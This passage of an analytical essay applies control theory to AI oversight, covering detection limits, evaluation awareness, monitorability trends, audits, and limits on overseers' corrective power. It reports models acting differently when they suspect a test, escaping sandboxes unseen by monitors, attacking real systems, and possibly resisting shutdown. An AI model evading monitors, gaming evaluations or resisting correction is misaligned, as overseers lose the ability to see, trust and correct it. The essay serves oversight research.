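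The number is 2s because a false reading can look the same as a true one. If two states, A and B, produce identical readings on every sensor outside a certain group of 2s, an attacker who controls half of that group can make them indistinguishable. When one half reports A and the other reports B, either the state is A and the attacker controls the half reporting B, or the reverse. Both explanations involve s false sensors and fit all the readings, so no analysis can tell them apart.

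Suppose a developer runs five evaluations, each of which either measures a particular deviation or doesn't respond to it. If the developer only needs to notice that something is wrong, fewer evaluations are enough, because one accurate reading will contradict the false ones.

| Evaluations that respond to the deviation | False ones the developer can see past | False ones the developer can at least notice |
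|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |

If only two of five evaluations respond to the kind of drift that matters, the five give no protection against even one false result. A developer who stops a model whenever its evaluations disagree gets more safety from the same evaluations, but also makes more unnecessary stops.

These results are theorems about linear plants with known equations and exact sensors. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) covers noisy sensors. For AI, choosing s is the most doubtful step. A model's general ability to recognize tests could corrupt the results of all five evaluations, much as a generic fault defeats every channel of a flight computer.

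Corrupting several kinds of evidence at once is harder than corrupting one. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish five kinds: a model's behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activity, the design of its memory, and training that makes it report honestly. They interviewed 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

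### Full access, partial understanding

Developers can record every number inside a model while it runs, so in the formal sense they can observe its entire state. But the deviation depends on some unknown combination of billions of those numbers, and the theorems guarantee only that the information is there, not that anyone can interpret it.

Interpretability researchers have scaled back their aim of completely understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team long had this aim but now concentrates on work that can improve safety within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

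Partial methods are making more progress. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and has found internal "thoughts" that do not appear in the model's output. According to Lindsey, such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already uses in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main safeguard. Detectability requires only that developers can see the deviations that grow, so partial reading could be enough. But to rely on it, they would need to know that the translation doesn't leave out what matters most.

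### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Overseers increasingly need these tools because an easier source of evidence is weakening. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and monitors read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may leave nothing for the monitor to read.

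Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AISI's tests of new models show many of the properties that monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had managed only problems of about six minutes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use this model's reasoning.

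The ability to reason silently doesn't show that a model uses it to hide anything. And recent models still have difficulty keeping specified content out of very long reasoning, even when AISI's testers tell them to leave it out.

Monitors that see only actions have also become less reliable. AISI tested whether models could leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, without setting off such a monitor. In the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it succeeded in roughly 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

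A person balancing a stick can see it just as well when it starts to fall. In AI oversight, the measurements suggest that overseers' view of the AI gets worse as it becomes more capable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* therefore recommends that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators, so that outsiders can follow the trend. This would at least reveal when overseers lose a way of observing the AI.

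### Models that suspect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and can believe it is being tested and still behave as usual.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether evaluation awareness affects what its models do. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The judge found such an effect in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent models, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).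 cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how much to adjust their confidence in the other results.

In the simple model, the share of tests that an AI recognizes determines whether oversight can keep its deviation bounded. Suppose that a deviation doubles every six months, that the overseers' gain is 0.3 per month, and that the AI hides its deviation completely in every test it recognizes but in no others. If it recognizes 60% of tests, the overseers see only 40% of the deviation, which reduces their effective gain to 0.12 per month. Under a steady disturbance of 0.05 per month, the true deviation then settles at about 11, compared with 0.27 if the AI recognized no tests. If it recognizes more than about 61% of tests, the deviation grows without limit. At 96%, it grows almost as fast as with no correction.

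If overseers knew the share, they could compensate by responding more strongly, though this would also amplify measurement errors. The main danger is a share that is unknown to them and rises from one model to the next.

This example is a worst case, and a test could also overstate the deviation, because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse than it otherwise would. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test.

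Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This advice seems right for an overseer, because the model was wrong about what was real and the people it attacked could not rely on it to be right next time. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so asking a model what it thinks is a poor substitute for observing what it does.

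### Records that nobody has searched

Overseers can also miss a deviation that their sensors have recorded. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had got into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and found three. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, and found in them a fourth incident, recorded in January.

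Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, but the search would have missed any incident in a transcript that the initial scan didn't pick out.

Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from people, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. In an OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, although stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Rein argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display this evidence as carefully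 as any other security system, because records are useful only if the agents cannot change them. In the theorem on false sensors, this protection keeps s small.

### What risk reports can establish

Outsiders rarely see a model's transcripts or internal activity, so they depend largely on what its developer reports. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour without the company knowing. Three of the four supporting arguments draw on experience with earlier models and on how the company trains its models, so in control terms they are predictions about the plant. The fourth is a measurement, because it relies on an assessment of the models themselves. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

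Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

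The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. In November, METR published a second review, with much more access, of the report's section on automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

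If risk is low because the AI's capabilities are limited, an unseen deviation could not yet do much harm, but the deviation may still be large and the sensors may not work. As capability grows, this protection weakens, and developers will need sensors that can replace it.

### Planting faults and looking for them blind

The most direct test of whether overseers can see well enough is to plant faults and ask people who don't know where the faults are to find them. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which four teams examined a model trained to have a hidden objective, and three of them found it. In another 2025 experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only talk to the models could not identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

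Three successes out of four is encouraging, but a sample that small is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. By the earlier calculation, one independent check per doubling time with a 75% success rate would keep the average deviation bounded, but not the average of x². If deviations grow quickly, real audits happen less than once per doubling time.

Some faults are harder to find. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher carried out projects on ten questions in AI safety and sabotaged some of the runs. Auditors examined individual runs without knowing whether they had been sabotaged, and struggled to catch the sabotage. This matters for plans to let AI systems do research on oversight, because a flaw in that research could weaken the sensors themselves.

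A test that uses models with planted faults also has to include models without them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor examined an openly available Llama model with no planted quirk. The auditor correctly concluded that the model had none in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the instructions the model had received. It usually reported a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which would fit almost any chatbot.

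An audit can also fail by being too cautious about raising an alarm. *CleanScore* (2026) addresses a different problem, whether models score unfairly well on published benchmark questions, but alignment audits also need the kind of error rates it measures. Its strict rule raised a false alarm in at most 0.4% of simulated audits. When the simulation included an unfair advantage of ten points, however, the rule detected it in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another.

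The table shows how useful two such audits would be if one model in ten had a hidden fault. The rates are illustrative but similar to those above.

| | Suspicious audit | Cautious audit |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 75% | 11% |
| Sound models flagged | 50% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a fault if flagged | 14% | 75% |
| Chance of a fault if cleared | 5% | 9% |

A clean result from the cautious audit lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9%. A developer who reports that an audit found no faults should therefore also report how often the same audit finds planted faults. For example, if auditors find all of 29 representative planted faults, they can be 95% confident that they would find at least 90% of such faults. They would have to repeat this test for each new generation of models, since an audit that worked on the last generation may not work on the next.

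monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators do this kind of checking inside AI companies, and have announced a pilot with OpenAI. Among the claims they want to test are that monitors cover every place where a company uses its models internally, that they would detect an AI system operating there without authorization, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. These correspond closely to what the theorems require, which is a sensor for every growing deviation, enough accurate information from it, and few enough false readings.

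Planted faults can represent only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of. To estimate how many incidents involving other kinds they have missed, developers could compare two independent searches of the same records, much as biologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one search finds eight incidents, another finds ten, and four appear in both, the estimated total is 8 × 10 / 4 = 20. Together the searches found 14, so about six remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same incidents, which is likely when the same AI model does both.

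## How strong the overseers' corrective powers must be

Overseers who see a deviation in time also need enough power to reverse it. In the simple model so far, the controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, however large it is, but real controllers have limits. A hand balancing a stick can move only so fast, and a company can switch off only the AI systems it runs. Once a controller reaches its limit, which engineers call saturation, its correction can't increase even if the deviation keeps growing.

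### The point of no return

Suppose that the correction can never exceed U per month in either direction. When overseers push as hard as they can against a positive deviation, and nothing else disturbs the plant, the equation becomes

dx/dt = p·x − U

The deviation x shrinks if it is below U/p and grows if it is above. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (Azmi, Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2021) proves that no controller of limited force can bring such a system back once it is beyond this point. The recoverable region is therefore |x| < U/p. A steady disturbance w that pushes x upwards uses up some of the force and lowers the upper limit to (U − w)/p.

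If a deviation doubles every six months when uncorrected, and overseers can correct it by at most 0.3 per month, they can reverse it only while it is below about 2.6. Near that limit, successful and failing corrections look similar for a long time. After six months of full effort, a deviation of 2.5 has fallen to 2.4, and one of 2.7 has risen to 2.8. After two years, the first is down to 1.0 and the second is up to 4.2.

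A delay τ again lets the deviation grow by a factor of e^(p·τ) before the first correction, so overseers can recover only if it started below

(U/p)·e^(−p·τ)

This limit halves with every doubling time of delay. The table gives the largest starting deviation from which they can recover.

| Delay | U = 0.3, doubling in 6 months | U halved | p doubled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
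| 3 months | 1.8 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1 year | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 years | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Halving U does as much harm as waiting one more doubling time. Doubling p does more harm, because it halves the limit and fits twice as many doublings into the same delay. Extra force makes up poorly for a late start, since overseers with ten times the force can start only about 20 months later, or ten months later if deviations double every three months.

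Force may also take time to build up. If it grows steadily at a rate r until it reaches U, the limit without any other delay becomes

(r/p²)·(1 − e^(−p·U/r))

Overseers who need six months to reach their full corrective force of 0.3 per month can recover from a deviation of up to 1.9, compared with 2.6 if they could apply that force immediately. Even if their force could keep growing forever at rate r, the limit would be r/p², where p is the rate at which an uncorrected deviation grows, so doubling p would cut the limit to a quarter.

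### Stable only near the balance point

Stein concludes that a stabilized unstable system is only "locally stable", meaning that it recovers from small disturbances but not from large ones, however good the controller is. For a linear plant this is a theorem, which holds whether the limit is on how strong a correction can be or on how fast it can change.

Overseers can't learn the limit of their corrective force from small disturbances. With a gain of 0.3 per month and a maximum correction of 0.3 per month, they reach full force only when the deviation, x, reaches 1. A steady disturbance of 0.10 per month holds x at 0.54, and one of 0.18 holds it at 0.98, as if their force were unlimited. A disturbance of 0.19 is too large for them to contain. The deviation passes the point of no return after 14 months, when it is rising by less than 0.02 a month and seems to be levelling off. It reaches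 1.1 after two and a half years and 6.3 after five.

Stein found the same pattern in a simulation of an X-29 controller with limits on how fast the control surfaces could move. The aircraft responded normally to small commands. Larger commands brought the surfaces to their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than that made the aircraft diverge. Stein advises restricting what operators can command and checking that the worst expected disturbance stays within the recoverable region.

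If deviations stop growing by themselves, there may be no point of no return. Azmi and colleagues study a model of chemical reactions that is unstable near one equilibrium but pulls very large deviations back. They prove that a limited force can stabilize it from any starting state if the limit is high enough. In their simulations, a simple controller and one that planned ahead both failed when the limit was about 1.6. At about 2.7, only the one that planned ahead succeeded.

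Suppose the running example similarly levelled off at a deviation of 10. A maximum correction of 0.45 per month would then allow recovery from any deviation, but a maximum of 0.3 would still leave a point of no return at a deviation of about 2.8. Recovery from a very large deviation would help only if people could repair the harm done in the meantime.

### The Gripen crashes

The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, was unstable by design, with a growth rate about half that of the X-29. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, and another Gripen crashed during a Stockholm air show in August 1993. According to Stein, both accidents involved growing oscillations with saturated actuators.

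A limit on speed affects large movements more than small ones. For example, a control surface that turns at most 40 degrees per second can follow a swing of 5 degrees about 1.3 times a second, but a swing of 20 degrees only about 0.3 times a second. If the pilot reverses a large command, the surface may still be moving in the original direction. The pilot sees no response, pushes harder and makes the next swing larger. According to a report by AGARD, NATO's former advisory group on aerospace research, modern control systems are susceptible to such effects because they are powerful and responsive.

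Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish investigation, describes how quickly the second aircraft was lost. As the pilot came out of a slow left turn at about 300 kilometres per hour, he briefly pushed the stick fully to the right. He reversed the stick after the aircraft had rolled about 20 degrees, but the aircraft still rolled some 20 degrees past level. While he was correcting this, the nose rose unexpectedly. After two swings in roll and pitch, he pulled the stick back. The aircraft reared up and stalled, and he ejected unhurt.

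The pilot gave extreme commands, and the control system accepted them. The investigators found no sign that his performance was impaired, and he had flown about 50 displays in the Gripen. They attribute both this crash and the one in 1989, when he was also the pilot, to deficiencies in the control system. Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash* adds that earlier tests had shown extreme commands could cause a loss of control. The Gripen's makers therefore knew something about where the recoverable region ended, but nothing reliably kept the pilot inside it. Saab redesigned the control laws after each crash, and the later redesign succeeded.

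An incident team can have a similar limit on speed. A team that can investigate and stop only a few agents an hour may deal promptly with one that misbehaves, but fall too far behind to catch up when 700 misbehave together, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its electrical supply. It was stable at full power, but at low power, more steam in its cooling tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. Stein estimates from the final rise in power that deviations grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, doubling in less than half a second. Controlling that is only as hard as balancing a ten-foot stick, and deviations in the X-29 grew at least three times as fast. In Stein's view, the operators lost control of the reactor because their remaining corrective force was too weak and acted too slowly.

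Stein's account relies on a seminar given in 1986. The rules allowed sustained operation only above 700 megawatts of heat, but power fell to 30 megawatts after an operator forgot to engage an automatic control. The operators raised it to 200 by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. They later withdrew more, leaving six to eight in the core when the rules required at least 30. They also disabled two sets of automatic shutdown circuits. When the test began and steam built up, the power controller inserted all the rods available to it at full speed, but power still rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

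Stein believes an automatic shutdown could have saved the plant even quite late that night. Stein also blames the designers for banning low-power operation without installing hardware to enforce the ban.

Hackaday's *The Soviet RBMK Reactor* (2021) blames the design even more, citing the flawed control rods as well as the instability at low power. The rods had graphite tips, so inserting them from the top, as in an emergency shutdown, could at first strengthen the reaction. This casts doubt on Stein's claim that an emergency shutdown would have saved the plant. Hackaday also notes that the grid's need for power delayed the test by 11 hours, and that the night shift had expected to look after a reactor already shutting down.

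Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test, wrote that operators sometimes had to make "up to 1000 manipulations per hour", or one every 3.6 seconds, while watching about 4,000 measurements, according to *Chernobyl Control Systems* (2026). Dyatlov had an obvious interest in defending the operators, but people with that workload would have had little attention left for how much corrective power they had in reserve.

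These readings are compatible, because the design made the reactor unstable and its shutdown unreliable, and the operators removed most of the remaining protection. The neutron equations are unstable in most reactors too, but the European Nuclear Society's *A Nuclear Reactor* explains that the fuel and the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons, usually weaken the reaction as they heat up. Designers who can make p negative in this way need much less corrective force.

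### What overseers can do, and how fast

In AI oversight, U combines several powers that differ greatly in speed, strength and cost.

| Power | Time to take effect | What it may fail to reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Faults that developers cannot measure | Computing power and a delayed model |
| Withholding a release | At once | Models already released or in use inside the company | Lost revenue and ground lost to rivals |
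| Restricting access | Minutes for one agent | Approved users and rivals' models | Less benefit to legitimate users |
| Shutdown | Hours to days | Copies on other people's computers | Loss of every service that depends on the model |
| Law | Months or years | Developers in other countries | Some useful activity becomes illegal or slower |

Retraining is the only one of these powers that changes the model itself, but it can be weak. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, a round of safety training recovered only a small part of what self-training had eroded.

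Withholding a release takes effect at once, because the developer only has to do nothing. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a planned release over safety concerns. But the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public waited only weeks for a successor. A developer can also keep using a model that it withholds from the public. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

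Restricted access is a compromise between releasing a model and withholding it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software before others had a model as good at hacking. Epoch AI, a research institute, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. If rivals followed the trend, the restriction could give defenders at most about seven months. But in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

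Shutdown is the strongest power over a single system if the system does not resist and the developer can find every copy. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI at first missed a version that was still running. Shutdown is also hard to use in moderation. Overseers can retrain a model slightly, but switching it off for even an hour may do serious harm if hospitals or banks rely on it, so they may hesitate until a deviation is large and needs the most force to correct.

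Law can compel companies that would not act voluntarily, but it is slow. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit is also only a request for a correction. Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits had asked a court to block further development of the most advanced models at five companies. Such an order would be a far stronger correction than any one developer can make to its own models, if a court granted it and the companies obeyed.

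Adding these powers together would overstate U, because a strong power that arrives late may correct less than a weak one that arrives early. If deviations double every six months, an immediate correction of 0.3 per month can reverse an initial deviation of up to 2.6, while a correction ten times as strong that starts two years later can reverse only 1.6. If deviations double every three months, these limits fall to 1.3 and 0.05. A law passed in advance avoids most of this delay, especially if it lets a regulator act without a new court case.

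### How human influence could shrink

U can also fall while overseers are relying on it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI seizes power. People steer institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence in a less visible way, because institutions need them to function.

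In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and the share that goes to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. Companies therefore have to produce what people want and pay people to produce it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. If AI systems did most of this work, companies and governments could ignore people's wishes much more easily.

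Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. This is evidence that people can lose influence when their state needs them less, but oil has never replaced officials and soldiers.

In the simple model, U falls as institutions need people less. Kulveit and colleagues also describe effects that would raise p. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more. Competition adds to the pressure, as Aguirre also argues. In an invented example, U halves and p doubles every five years from the values above. The limit U/p falls from 2.6 to 0.65 after five years and 0.16 after ten. After about eight years, overseers can no longer reverse a deviation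 of 0.27, which they could easily have reversed at the start.

The process could be hard to notice because people's lives might improve while it happened. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs. Some remedies would also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and supported everyone who lost their job, people would depend on a state that was ceasing to need them.

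### Objections

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose power. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and the computers, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned their own income, governments could tax it. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few owners and officials. He guesses that, if developers solve technical alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

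This objection is strong against the claim that nobody would be in control, but it offers little comfort to most people, because only a few could use U. Ownership depends on a state to enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states to become less responsive too. Davidson replies that if alignment is solved, the heads of a few governments and companies would have truthful AI advisers, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost power themselves.

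Davidson also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. In the simple model, waiting makes sense only if U lasts. In the example of shrinking influence, overseers who waited eight years would be too weak to correct the problem, even if they had learned exactly how. Help from AI could offset this by adding to U, but only if the AI served the people who were losing influence.

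Another objection is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička says they portray a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although the history of technology is full of conflict and reversals. People may also react to what they expect from AI before it arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. In control terms, U could rise as people become alarmed.

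Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organize, and answer that pressure in the economy, politics and culture would undermine attempts to resist in any one of them. Their suggested limits on AI, such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, would give up some of AI's benefits, which would give companies and countries a reason to evade the limits. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

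### Signs of dependence and resistance

Investment is making AI more expensive to stop. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, 2026). The total includes some items unrelated to AI, and it includes leases of up to 30 years, which a company must usually pay whether or not its models are running. These commitments give companies and their investors a strong reason to oppose a long shutdown, though they do not prevent one.

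Dependence is growing inside organizations too. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so withdrawing it would slow the company's work, including its work on safety. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organizations which replace staff with AI save money immediately but don't notice that they are losing the ability to do the work themselves. The paper relies more on argument than on measurement, and it acknowledges that AI can complement people's work in well-governed settings. If it is right, a company might not discover that it can't manage without an AI system until it tries to switch the system off.

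People may also lose influence while still nominally doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output no longer reflects their human members' values, important work could gradually diverge from what people want.

Local votes on data centres are also evidence of the resistance that Jedlička expects. In November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). People can therefore still hinder the industry, but these votes have much less effect on models that already exist, and companies can build elsewhere.

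Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence through measures such as AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how well elections still change policy. These measures would show whether people's influence was weakening, but not how large a deviation they could still reverse. Practicing a shutdown would test that more directly. For example, a hospital could run for a day without its AI systems to find out what a shutdown would disrupt and whether its staff can still do the work.

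## Where the comparison with control engineering fails

A practice shutdown would show how well a hospital's staff can cope, but not how an AI system would behave if it wanted to stay on. A stick or an aircraft has no preference about being corrected. Engineers also know the equations that govern its motion, can measure how far it is from balance, and can usually build another after a crash. AI oversight differs on all of these points. Some of these differences invalidate earlier results, others do not, and at least one could make oversight easier.

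### An AI that anticipates its overseers

Engineers have mathematics for disturbances that behave like an opponent. In a differential game, two players continuously push on the same system, one to keep the deviation small and the other to enlarge it. Robust control uses such games to design controllers for the worst case. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Bulgakov asked how far pushes of limited size could move a system. In their version, the opponent has a fixed limit on its total disturbance over the whole game. The controller commits to each correction before the opponent chooses its push, so the calculation already allows for any advantage an AI would gain by predicting its overseers perfectly.

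Control engineers usually assume a limit on the opponent's energy, the sum of the squared pushes. *Competitive Control* (2021) describes the standard method, H-infinity control, as minimizing the worst-case cost per unit of this energy. In the six-month example with a gain of 0.3 per month, a steady push of 0.05 holds the deviation at 0.27. An opponent who concentrated the energy of five years of such pushes at the worst time could raise the deviation to 0.64, but provably no higher.

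These guarantees all need a limit on the opponent's strength. *Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory* (2020) states that "z cannot be kept bounded if w is not", where z is the output and w is the disturbance. For aircraft, the limit comes from physics. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) give the example of collision avoidance, where engineers assume limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack.

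Bajcsy and Fisac want to extend this method to AI. Their safety filter would replace any AI action that could lead to serious harm later. For instance, a chatbot helping a child cook would specify a microwave-safe bowl, in case the child picked a metal one. They prove that the filter prevents every failure the AI can recognize, as long as its predictions are accurate and the person's behaviour stays within an assumed range. Here the AI is the controller and the person is the opponent with limited moves. Oversight reverses these roles, and people will find it much harder to list what a more capable AI might do.

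Developers can limit what an agent can do by restricting its permissions, such as its access to passwords or the internet. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test environment that the company had meant to isolate, so the real limit was higher than the intended one. The earlier ceiling of W/(k − p) on what an opponent can achieve therefore holds only where developers can enforce W and protect the controller and its sensors. The limits on delay and information still hold, because an opponent can only make them stricter. A strategic AI makes oversight harder overall, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists control of such systems as a particularly challenging research problem.

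### An AI that helps its overseers

An AI might also want people to correct it. The best-known analysis is the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that an AI unsure of its true objective has a reason to keep its off switch working, because a person's decision to use the switch is evidence that continuing would be bad.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to two probabilities, one for what the person prefers and one for whether the person acts rationally. In an invented example, an AI's plan has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the AI waits for an overseer who always judges correctly, the average is 6. The average falls to 4 if the overseer misjudges 20% of plans and to 2, the same as acting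 immediately, if the overseer misjudges 40%.

When the stakes are equal like this, the AI does better by waiting only if the overseer is wrong less often than the AI's plans are. An AI whose plans were wrong 5% of the time would have a reason to bypass an overseer who was wrong 10% of the time. This reason to defer therefore weakens as AI becomes more capable than its overseers, and an overconfident AI would stop deferring even sooner.

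The game also assumes an AI that already wants to serve people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such an AI a difficult open problem, and proposes a way to turn any goal into one that makes the AI accept updates. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that even an aligned AI may resist shutdown when it knows something its overseer doesn't. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds by proving that a small set of goals, including honesty and avoiding irreversible actions, guarantees corrigibility in a version of that game. Developers would still have to train an AI that really had those goals.

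If they succeeded, the earlier theorems would still hold, but with a smaller p. An AI that instantly corrected half of its own drift would halve p, which would double the longest delay overseers could tolerate and halve the information they needed. In the six-month example, the simplest limit on delay would rise from about 8.7 months to about 17. No aircraft reduces its own instability in this way unless engineers add a controller. This difference could make oversight much easier.

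### No agreed target

One reader of Millidge's post, *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, objected that a controller is only as good as the feedback it receives. If developers could measure how far a model was from the target, the reader added, they could adjust its weights until the distance was zero and would not need control theory. This goes too far, since x includes things that new weights can't undo, such as escaped copies or a hospital's dependence on AI. But the reader is right about feedback. Suppose that every measurement is too low by b. The deviation then settles at

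k·b / (k − p)

With a gain of 0.3 per month and a six-month doubling time, the deviation is 1.6 times the measurement error, and with a gain of 0.12 it is 27 times the error. In a stable plant, where p is negative, the deviation would be smaller than the error. A wrong target therefore causes a larger deviation when the plant is unstable, and correcting more often doesn't remove it.

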